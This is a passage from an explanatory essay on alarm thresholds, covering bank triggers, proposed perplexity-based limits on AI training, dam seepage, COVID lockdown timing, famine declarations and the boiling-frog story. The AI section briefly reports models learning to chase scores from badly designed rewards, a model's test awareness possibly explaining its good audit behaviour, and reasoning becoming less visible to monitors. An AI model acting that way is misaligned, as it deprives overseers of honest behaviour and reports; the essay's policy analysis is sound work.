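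The problem changes if intervention hurts shareholders. Suppose it takes 10 from the value of their shares, and the supervisor intervenes at any price below 50. A bank worth 55 without intervention can trade at 55, and the supervisor does nothing. But if traders expect an intervention, the bank can also trade at 45, which triggers the intervention. The alarm has caused the fall in value that seemed to justify it. *On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) studies a related case, in which bonds turn into shares when the bank's share price falls to a set level. It shows that if the conversion moves value between shareholders and bondholders, there may be several consistent prices or none.

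These are models, and real traders know less than the ones in the example. Some real supervisors also know quite a lot. Prices can still be used as triggers, but if the announced response would change the price, supervisors need a second source of information about the bank.

### Text prediction as a limit on AI

When lawmakers set a threshold at a fixed number of training operations, the capability it corresponds to rises every year as methods improve. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs should compare how well their models predict, a measure that reflects some of that improvement. Pachocki (2026) argued that developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a predictor on a very large body of text.

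This process is called *pretraining*. The model sees the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after the first three words the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 20 percent. The negative natural logarithm of 0.2 is about 1.61. Doing the same for every token in a long text and averaging the results gives the *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity:

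loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50 percent every time would have a loss of 0.69.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. The losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

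Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68 but admits not knowing what they will be. At the recent pace, a successor to the unreleased model would reach 0.70 within about two and a half months and 0.68 within four months. At the old pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken roughly a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 well over two years. These dates are rough because the period of faster progress covers less than a year and few models, but they leave little time to negotiate a limit.

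Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should begin.

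### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own losses and calling the measure an excellent research tool. But Kaplan thought it had three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it does not account for *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the reply by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the underlying figures. The capability score in the table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

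| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so losses can only be compared within a company. OpenAI's score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss moved by 0.002. A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a model with a low loss has at least a certain level of ability, but a model with a high loss is not necessarily weak. This makes loss unsuitable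 as an alarm, because people need to be able to trust the reassuring reading, which here is a high loss.

The pairs are valid examples, but favourable ones. Losses this close suggest that the models in each group share a pretrained model or have very similar ones. If so, the comparison isolates the effect of later training at a time when reasoning models were new. The last two rows, which Kaplan's argument did not single out, provide a more recent test. Their losses are almost equal, and their scores differ by 3.6 points, much less than in the pairs. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, those with lower losses have mostly had higher scores.

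A long stretch of OpenAI's own record supports Kaplan, however. The blogger thezvi (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Anyone watching only this indicator would have seen very little change between 2023 and late 2025. Part of that flatness could be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that measurement explains the shape of the curve. All the models in Kaplan's OpenAI comparison came after this change in tokenization.

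Even within pretraining, loss does not directly measure accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a mathematical paper from January 2026, shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. For example, two models might answer the same ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. The second gives the right answer 95 percent nine times and 30 percent once, so it gets one question wrong, but its average loss is only 0.17.

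### Where the effort would go

Kaplan's second worry is that a limit on pretraining alone could lead labs to shift effort to a later stage of training. They could put a smaller, cheaper pretrained model through much more reinforcement learning, or even move ordinary text prediction into that stage.

Labs had started shifting effort away from pretraining before anyone proposed a limit on loss. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI largely assumed that more capable models would come from bigger pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. Caputo also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be hitting a wall. The recent fall in losses contradicts this, but the shift to other methods was real. It was drift as long as no rule provoked it. A limit on loss would give every lab near the limit another reason to make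 the same shift.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts capability score from loss and release date, using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would continue, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent.

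On these figures, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov observes that this might be the right amount. But the 52 percent comes from a period when labs were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would presumably spend the money they saved on whatever was still allowed, so the true figure would be higher. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models, the ones that matter here.

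Kaplan argues that the displaced effort would also be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which might explain its good behaviour. The audits also did not compare light reinforcement learning with heavy, and the argument depends on that comparison.

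OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of it. Kaplan concedes this but expects better pretraining to also improve the models that do the monitoring. Neither OpenAI nor Kaplan's company has shown which effect is larger.

### How easy it would be to game

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a lab could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how training winds down at the end or add other goals to the pretraining objective, and reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good model. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks this is likely because customers do not pay for a low loss. To get a worse score on a broad capability test, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor has a better chance of catching a lie. In Ivanov's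 extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives some real text a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

Two writers on the forum LessWrong had already disagreed about this on the day of Pachocki's post, in a discussion of *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity "very Goodhartable", for much the same reason as Kaplan. David Manheim, who wrote the post under discussion and co-authored the Goodhart taxonomy, thought perplexity was harder to game than most of the plausible alternatives, but trivially easy to game if a lab deliberately sabotages its score on a known dataset.

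They may have had different kinds of gaming in mind. Labs have long had reasons to look good on benchmarks, and it is hard to fake a low loss on text that a model has never seen. Under a limit, a lab near the line has a reason to look bad instead, and Stein-Perlman seems right about that case. Secret test text would stop a lab from sabotaging its score on one dataset, but a lab that weakened its model's predictions in general would get a worse score on any text. OpenAI's published record is more trustworthy because it came before any limit, when nobody gained from a high loss.

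Stein-Perlman and Manheim agreed more about the limit as a whole. Both thought a rule that covers only pretraining was not enough. Stein-Perlman added that labs would keep finding better methods while they waited at the limit, and preferred to cap computing power or delay the use of new models. Manheim wanted all training to stop until there were agreed rules.

Manheim's post was about tokens. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.70. If the other splits it into 1,820, its loss per token is 0.50. With a limit set at 0.70, the second model would appear to be far past it and the first would have only just reached it, even though they perform equally well. Dividing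 the total loss by something both companies count in the same way, such as characters, fixes this. Ivanov made a correction of this kind, and three OpenAI employees quickly replied to Manheim that adjusting for the difference was easy and that they were not yet making a specific proposal. The adjustment is easy, as they said, but if the final rule left it out, a lab could also game the limit by changing its tokens.

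OpenAI's broader defence rests on the phrase "and other measurements", and much depends on how a rule would combine them. If labs have to stop when any one measurement reaches its line, a lab gains nothing by gaming its loss so long as another measurement still catches the model. If they have to stop only when all the measurements reach their lines, a lab can keep going by gaming the easiest one. The measurements also have to fail for different reasons. Kaplan's preferred set has a fair chance of meeting that condition: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors inside the labs to check the results. American bank supervisors already act on the worst of several ratios, but capital is the numerator in every one, so a bank that overstates the value of its loans improves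 them all at once.

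## How far a growing danger runs before the response takes effect

Suppose the measurements are good and nobody games them. The danger still keeps growing between the moment it reaches the line and the moment the response starts to work. The delay has much the same parts at a dam, in an epidemic and in a famine:

| Source of delay | Invented dam | Epidemic | Famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator trails the danger | Water takes days to get from the damaged core to the weir | Patients reach hospital a week or more after infection | People die after months without enough food |
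| People collect and check the data | The technician comes once a week and repeats a surprising reading | Hospitals report admissions and officials add them up | Survey teams interview households, and a committee reviews the results |
| Someone decides | The owner accepts the loss of water | Ministers agree on restrictions | Donors commit money |
| The action takes time to work | The operators need 8 weeks to lower the reservoir | People who are already infected go on falling ill | Agencies buy food and ship it |

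The lead time starts at the alarm, so it leaves out the top two rows, although the danger grows during those as well.

### The highest safe line

Some dangers grow in proportion to their size. Seeping water that carries soil away widens its own path, which lets more water through. Let *g* be the weekly growth rate, *L* the lead time in weeks and *F* the seepage at which the dam fails. If the alarm goes off at *c*, seepage reaches *c*(1 + *g*) after one week, *c*(1 + *g*)² after two, and *c*(1 + *g*)ᴸ by the time the reservoir is down. This must not exceed *F*, so the highest safe line is

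*c* = *F* / (1 + *g*)ᴸ

With failure at 200 litres a minute, the formula gives these lines:

| Weekly growth | Highest safe line, 8-week lead time | Highest safe line, 4-week lead time | Time from 100 litres to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 135 | 165 | 14.2 weeks |
| 10% | 93 | 137 | 7.3 weeks |
| 20% | 47 | 96 | 3.8 weeks |

The owner's line of 100 is safe if seepage grows 5 percent a week, but too late at 10 or 20 percent. The line is safe up to about 9 percent, the rate at which seepage doubles in 8 weeks. Bigger outlets that emptied the reservoir in 4 weeks would make the same line safe at 10 percent and very nearly safe at 20. Delays in noticing the seepage also lower the safe line. If seepage passes the line just after the technician has left, nobody knows for another week, and at 10 percent growth that week lowers the safe line from 93 to 85.

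A long lead time is much less of a problem when growth is linear. If seepage rises by *r* litres a minute each week, the highest safe line is *F* − *rL*. For a rise of 5 a week, that is 160, and doubling the lead time from 8 to 16 weeks lowers it to 120. With proportional growth of 10 percent a week, the same doubling lowers the line from 93 to 44.

Early readings may not show whether growth is linear or proportional. Suppose seepage rises from 50 to 55 in a week. Two weeks later it will be at 65 if growth is linear and 67 if it is proportional, and a rain shower could account for the difference. But the dam has 30 weeks from the first reading if growth is linear and 14 and a half if it is proportional. Statistical methods can detect a change in growth sooner than a person can by eye, though they also need data.

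Now suppose the engineer's best guess is 10 percent, but anything from 5 to 15 percent is plausible. With the line at 93, growth of 5 percent would bring seepage to 138 by the time the reservoir is down, so the operators would have acted earlier than necessary. Growth of 15 percent would bring it to 285, and the dam would have failed weeks before the reservoir was down. The line has to be at 65 for the dam to be safe at 15 percent. An engineer who is less sure of the growth rate therefore needs a lower line, even if the best guess stays the same, and a lower line means more false alarms for the owner.

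### Hospital beds as an alarm

Hospital admissions during an epidemic reflect infections from a week or two earlier. They otherwise seem like a good indicator, because hospitals count their patients anyway, whereas the number of known infections depends on how many people get tested. Full wards are also a large part of what governments fear.

Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues estimated in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) that confirmed cases in England grew by about 21 percent a day in March 2020, before restrictions had an effect. At that rate, cases double in less than four days. Suppose patients enter hospital 10 days after infection, and new infections stop growing on the day of the alarm. Admissions still rise for another 10 days, to 6.7 times their level at the alarm (1.21¹⁰). The alarm can therefore be set no higher than 15 percent of the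 daily admissions that hospitals can handle, or 4 percent if ministers take a week to decide.

Intensive care is worse, because patients get there later. With 14 days between infection and arrival, the two figures are 7 percent and 2 percent. At 2 percent of capacity, an intensive care unit looks normal, and a minister would struggle to justify closing schools.

Confirmed cases were also a slow indicator. The first full day of England's mandatory lockdown was 24 March, and Arnold and colleagues found that it did not affect the growth of cases until between 3 and 7 April, 10 to 14 days later. Undercounting has a similar effect to delay. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than previously estimated. When cases grow by 21 percent a day, an estimate of one quarter of the true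 number is about a week out of date.

A national figure also hides local differences. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (*Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, 2020) pointed out that measures triggered everywhere at once can come too early in some places and too late in others. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, 2021) estimated that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of England. If infections grew by 21 percent a day both in London and in a region two weeks behind it, London would have had about 14 times as many per person.

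### What one week was worth in 2020

Several groups have estimated how earlier action would have changed the first wave of COVID-19 by fitting a model to the real epidemic, then rerunning it with the measures starting on an earlier date. *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) did this for US counties, using reported infections, deaths and movement data from 15 March to 3 May. Knock's and Arnold's teams both studied England. Knock's model tracks people through infection, hospital and care homes, while Arnold's multiplies each day's cases by a growth factor.

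| Model | What moves | One week earlier | Another date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei, Kandula and Shaman | All US control measures | 57% fewer reported infections and 54% fewer deaths by 3 May | Two weeks earlier: 89% fewer of both |
| Arnold and colleagues | England's voluntary measures and its lockdown | 74% fewer cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June | Two weeks earlier: 93% fewer cases |
| Knock and colleagues | England's voluntary measures and its lockdown | 25,600 deaths by 1 July instead of 48,600 | One week later: 132,800 deaths |

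The US percentages are those Arnold and colleagues cite. The preprint of the US study had slightly higher figures, with a 95 percent interval of 46 to 62 percent for deaths, according to a 2020 summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness. Knock's figure of 25,600 has an interval of 15,900 to 38,400. In that model, locking down a week later would have added more than three times as many deaths as locking down a week earlier would have prevented.

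Arnold's percentages follow almost entirely from the growth rate. Cases growing by 21 percent a day multiply by 3.8 in a week, so starting every measure a week earlier reduces cases by 74 percent. Starting two weeks earlier reduces them by 93 percent. Disputing these figures therefore means disputing either the growth rate or the assumption that the same measures would have worked equally well earlier. The assumption seems weaker, since people might have been less willing to stay at home when fewer of those around them were ill. Arnold's team also assumed that the same share of confirmed cases would have died.

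Reviewers at the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium, a project at Johns Hopkins University, also objected that the US study lumps all control measures together and that its results apply mainly to densely populated areas. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures also came sooner, so some of the deaths averted by July might only have been postponed. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of orders had only a modest effect on when cases and deaths peaked, although the effect was relatively strong in regions that acted late. However, the date of the peak is a poor guide to how many people died.

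Knock's figures became famous in November 2025. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) called the four UK governments' response "too little, too late" and concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. According to the Inquiry, England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July if the government had imposed the lockdown on or immediately after 16 March. The Inquiry's executive summary went further and stated that modelling had "established" a 48 percent reduction in deaths. The academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry was presenting speculative modelling as settled fact, as GB News reported in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

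The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation also criticised the wording, without questioning the Inquiry's conclusions. Its February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, called "established" overconfident and raised a problem with the counterfactual. The Inquiry's sentence mentions only the lockdown, but Neil Ferguson, whose team built the model, had confirmed that it moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive, but said that the Inquiry's finding about timing rested on all the evidence and was unchanged.

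A rough calculation with Arnold's growth factors gives about 40 percent fewer cases if only the lockdown moves a week earlier, and 74 percent fewer if the voluntary measures move too. The voluntary measures had already slowed growth to about 6 percent a day, so moving the lockdown alone removes a week of that slower growth, while moving both removes a week of growth at 21 percent a day. The Inquiry was right that a week mattered a great deal, which follows from the growth rate alone, but the figure of 23,000 does not apply to the scenario it described.

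### The famine line

The line for famine is partly a count of the dead. Governments, UN agencies and charities grade hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which runs from Phase 1 to Phase 5. According to FEWS NET (2024), a famine-warning network set up by the US government, an area is in famine, Phase 5, when it meets three criteria:

- at least 20 percent of the population face an extreme lack of food;
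- at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished;
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

People die in large numbers before an area reaches the famine line. USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) gives a death rate of 1 to 2 people per 10,000 a day for Phase 4. At a rate of 1.9, still below the famine line, a district of a million people would lose 190 a day, compared with 37 at the 2010 average for sub-Saharan Africa of 0.37. That is about 4,600 more deaths a month than normal.

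The UN declared famine in parts of southern Somalia on 20 July 2011. By then about 120,000 people had died, according to Global Issues' *Another Somalian Famine* (2017). That is nearly half of the 258,000 excess deaths estimated for October 2010 to April 2012 in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia* (Checchi and Robinson, 2013). Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected without the emergency. The expected number is hard to know for Somalia, and other ways of estimating it give excess death totals as low as 143,000. Surveys also covered little of the period before May 2011, so the number of deaths before the declaration comes mostly from a statistical model. By every method, excess deaths began months before the declaration, in October or December 2010.

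The way agencies measured deaths delayed the alarm further. Survey teams asked households who had died in the previous three months. If the death rate climbs steadily from 1 to 3 deaths per 10,000 people a day over that time, the survey gives an average of 2, so the area only just reaches the famine line when the current rate is already 3. The first surveys of the year usually took place in June or July. Before 2011, nearly all surveys in Somalia had found rates below 2. In July 2011, the next surveys in Lower Shabelle and among displaced people in Mogadishu found rates between 4.3 and 6.1, two to three times the famine line. Checchi and Robinson suggested moving the first round to between February and April, and sending extra teams whenever conditions seemed to be getting worse.

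Better surveys would have removed only part of the delay. Global Issues reports 16 early warnings before the UN acted. Fighting and restrictions on relief agencies also kept aid out of much of the south. Every IPC phase is supposed to prompt action, but Checchi and Robinson concluded that agencies mobilised appreciable aid only once deaths and other indicators had reached Phase 5 levels. Philippe Lazzarini, then the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Somalia, acknowledged in UN News' *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (2013) that "we could have done more before famine was declared".

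### Why agencies keep a line that is always late

When the indicator is the harm itself, the formula for a safe line can give a value below the normal level. Suppose an agency wants to keep the death rate below 1 per 10,000 a day, the rate grows by 25 percent a month, and food takes four months to arrive. The highest safe line is 1/1.25⁴, or 0.41. But Checchi and Robinson put the normal rate in southern and central Somalia at 0.5 to 0.8, so the alarm would always have been on. Any line above that range would have triggered too late for food to arrive before the rate reached 1.

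An earlier warning needs an indicator that changes before people die. Checchi and Robinson's model predicts deaths partly from how much grain a labourer could buy with a day's wage two months earlier. Its predictions should come within 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day of the true rate about 77 percent of the time. This is useful, but when the threshold is 2, an error of more than 0.5 in nearly a quarter of cases is large. The lowest wages, measured in grain, also went with far more deaths where there was no aid, so the same wage could indicate different levels of danger.

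Agencies have a good reason to keep the strict definition of famine. Governments at war may deny that their people are starving, and donors can always find a reason to wait for more evidence, but a survey that has counted the dead is much harder to dispute than a harvest forecast. FEWS NET and similar organisations do not classify an area as in famine until the Famine Review Committee has examined the case. This protects the word from overuse, and people still pay attention to it. Protecting the word is a less convincing reason to wait for a declaration before sending food. Arif Husain, chief economist of the World Food Programme, told UN News (2024) that famine is in a way an admission of collective failure.

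The definition is still in use. According to Action Against Hunger's *What is famine*, there was officially famine in the Occupied Palestinian Territories and two regions of Sudan as of November 2025. In October 2026, the International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reported that child malnutrition in two camps in South Darfur was above the famine threshold, which meets only one of the three criteria. The same month, the IPC's alert *SUDAN* (2026) warned that malnutrition and excess deaths were likely to worsen unless aid increased immediately.

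The IPC also issues warnings before any area meets the criteria. In September 2026, *SOMALIA* (2026) warned that, in a plausible worst case, flooding from El Niño could lead to famine among displaced people around the city of Baidoa. In November the IPC's update, also titled *SOMALIA* (2026), withdrew the warning because the severe flooding had not come. Food sent to Baidoa because of the warning would still have been needed, since the displaced people there were still in Phase 4.

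## Why slow change goes unnoticed: the boiling frog tested

At a dam with no written threshold for seepage, the alarm depends on somebody noticing that the seepage has grown. People are supposed to be bad at noticing slow growth. The usual illustration is a frog that jumps out of hot water but sits still until it dies if the water starts cool and heats slowly. German physiologists tested this in the nineteenth century, and the results depended on how slowly they heated the water and how much of the frog's brain they had removed.

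### What happened to the frogs

In 1869 Friedrich Goltz, who was trying to locate the soul, heated frogs in water from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water, but an intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C.

Heinzmann (1872), a medical student in Jena, used much slower heating in *Ueber die Wirkung sehr allmäliger Aenderungen thermischer Reize auf die Empfindungsnerven* to test whether a frog could die without ever trying to escape. Frogs with destroyed cerebral hemispheres usually sat still until they were stiff from the heat, at 37 to 40 °C. Intact frogs were harder to work with, and two that hung from a hook through the jaw struggled. Heinzmann then put an intact frog on moss in a basin of water, behind a cardboard screen, where it could jump away at any moment. The water warmed from 23 to 39 °C in 95 minutes, and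 the frog never moved. Several others died in the same way.

Many more trials with intact frogs failed. A slammed door could make a frog move, and any movement put the result in doubt. In a matching experiment with cold, one frog tried to escape at −4 °C. Heinzmann found no disturbance to explain this and assumed that the frog had moved of its own accord. If every trial in which a frog moves is excluded, all the remaining frogs will have sat still. Heinzmann's paper is therefore good evidence that an intact frog can die like this, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

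Carl Fratscher got the same result in 1875 with two intact frogs and even slower heating. A third frog tried to escape after Fratscher turned up the flame. The American biologist William Sedgwick reviewed these experiments in 1888 and concluded that their results differed from Goltz's because the heating rates differed.

Modern biologists mostly reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, called it "entirely incorrect" in 2002, because frogs in standard heat tests become more and more active and jump out if they can. But those tests heat the water by about 1 °C a minute, six times as fast as Heinzmann did.

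In a closer test, *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits* (Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho, 2020), researchers warmed young bullfrogs in a dry metal container with a half-open lid. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate made no detectable difference.

| Experiment | Animal | Heating (°C a minute) | Result |
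|---|---|---|---|
| Goltz | Brain removed | 3.8 | Stayed |
| Goltz | Intact | 3.8 | Tried to escape from 25 °C |
| Heinzmann | Cerebral hemispheres destroyed | 0.4 | Tried to escape at 32 °C |
| Heinzmann | Intact, free to jump | 0.17 | Sat still and died |
| Fratscher | Intact, two frogs | 0.12–0.13 | Stayed until they stopped breathing |
| Fratscher | Intact | 0.13, then 0.6 | Tried to escape during the faster heating |
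| Guevara-Molina and colleagues | Intact and hydrated, in air | 0.17–0.87 | All 15 left |

The bullfrogs that warmed most slowly did so at about the same rate as Heinzmann's frog and still left. But they were in air, and the average warming rate was 0.30, so the experiment provides little evidence about the slowest heating. Nobody seems to have retested Fratscher's rates with a modern design.

Heinzmann's frogs may have stayed in the water because they could no longer jump by the time it was hot enough to make them, rather than because it warmed slowly. When Heinzmann suddenly dipped a frog's leg into warm water, the frog usually reacted only if the water was at 36 to 38 °C, but frogs that had warmed up slowly lost their reflexes at about 37 °C. But speed mattered too, because one of the frogs with damaged brains sat still up to 34 °C and then reacted when the temperature accidentally rose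 by a degree all at once.

In a separate test, Guevara-Molina and colleagues found that hydrated bullfrogs lost the ability to turn over at an average of 36.8 °C. That is less than a degree above the temperature at which the others had left, or about three minutes of heating at 0.3 °C a minute. A healthy bullfrog therefore has something like a level trigger, which works at every heating rate tested but goes off late. Dehydration could disable this trigger. Of 15 frogs that had lost a fifth of their weight as water, eight stayed in the container and died, although they could still move. They may have stopped sensing the danger, or stayed put to save water, as a dried-out frog under a stone would.

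Lobsters and crayfish that stay still in slowly heated water may still notice the heat, so they are weak evidence for the boiling frog story. Fregin and Bickmeyer (2016), in *Electrophysiological Investigation of Different Methods of Anesthesia in Lobster and Crayfish*, warmed three lobsters and seven crayfish by about 1 °C a minute, and all of them died without trying to escape. But a clamp held each animal by its shell, and animals put straight into boiling water didn't flip their tails either, even though electrodes recorded a burst of activity in their nerves.

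So the frog is a poor illustration of the idea that living things cannot notice gradual change, but it better illustrates a narrower point about change triggers. An alarm that responds only to the speed of a change will not go off if the change is slow enough, however high the level gets.

### Changes too gradual to register

Heinzmann also tried the experiment on people. Heinzmann put two fingers in a glass of mercury while the head of the laboratory controlled the heating from behind a screen, and did not notice the mercury warm from 35.8 to 37.1 °C over seven minutes. A sudden rise to 38.3 °C was obvious. Other people sometimes mistook cooling for warming. These were a few casual trials, but anyone who has stayed in a bath as it cooled will find them believable.

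Instruments solve this problem. A thermometer registers a rise of 1.3 degrees whether it takes seven seconds or seven years. A technician can use a weir to measure a one-tenth increase in a trickle that they would never see by eye.

People can still underrate a slow change when the measurements are in front of them. Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, using graphs of a town's climate history. Some participants saw winter temperatures, which varied from year to year but gradually rose. Others saw only whether the lake had frozen each winter. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, they generated both data sets with equally strong trends. They then asked participants how much climate change had affected the town.

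Across experiments with 799 participants, people who had seen the lake record gave higher ratings, by 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.26 to 0.54). With that difference, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 61 percent of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, even though they had seen no temperatures. The result held with real lakes and real weather. Further experiments suggested that a run of frozen winters followed by a run of open ones looks like a sudden shift, even when the warming is steady.

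Forgetting can't explain this, because every participant could see the whole record on screen. However, the ratings are impressions of a graph, and a stronger impression may not lead anyone to act.

The finding suggests that a written alarm line should make slow growth more noticeable, because it turns a curve into a yes-or-no record. But the record only changes when the readings are near the line. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below zero, and winters vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If that average warms from −6 to −4 °C, the chance of a frozen lake falls from 99.9 to 98 percent, too small a change for people on the shore to notice. The same amount of warming from −2 to 0 °C reduces the chance from 84 to 50 percent. Someone who records only "frozen" or "not frozen" will miss the early part of the change and then think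 that it came suddenly. For the same reason, the dam's technician should keep recording the litres as well as whether they passed 100.

### When the baseline moves

Instruments help less if the idea of what is normal has shifted for the person reading them. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the baseline. The stocks shrink during that career, the next generation starts from the smaller stocks, and nobody measures the whole loss. One of Pauly's examples is a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna later became so scarce there that his complaint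 is hard to believe.

Pauly offered an argument and some anecdotes. Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues tested the argument in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005) by interviewing 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs.

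Those comparisons exaggerate the shift in perception, because someone who has fished for forty years has had more time to watch a species disappear and more days from which to pick the best one. It is more telling that few young fishers realised large fish had ever been common, although people who remembered them still lived in the same communities. The interviews covered only what fishers knew, so they don't show whether a young fisher with a better sense of the past would catch any less.

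A baseline can also move within one person's memory. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast this happens by looking at when Americans talk about the weather. According to UC Davis, they used 2.18 billion tweets with known locations, posted between March 2014 and November 2016. Because that period is too short to watch people get used to a new climate, the researchers compared places whose temperatures had changed differently in the years before. If a warm week in March drew fewer comments where recent Marches had also been warm, people there had presumably come to expect it.

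On this evidence, people judge the weather mainly against the past two to eight years. Against that baseline, the warming that climate models project would be barely distinguishable from zero throughout this century, even though the total rise is large.

A steadily growing danger can reach failure unnoticed if it grows slowly enough and people judge it against a recent average. Suppose the dam's technician has no written alarm level, treats the average of the past five yearly readings as normal, and worries when the current reading is 20 litres a minute above that. With steady growth, that average equals the reading from three years ago. If seepage grows by 6 litres a minute each year, the current reading is never more than 18 above normal, so seepage can go from 40 to 200, where the dam fails, in under 27 years without worrying the technician. If it grew by 7 a year, the gap would reach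 21 in the fifth year, and the technician would raise the alarm at a reading of only 75.

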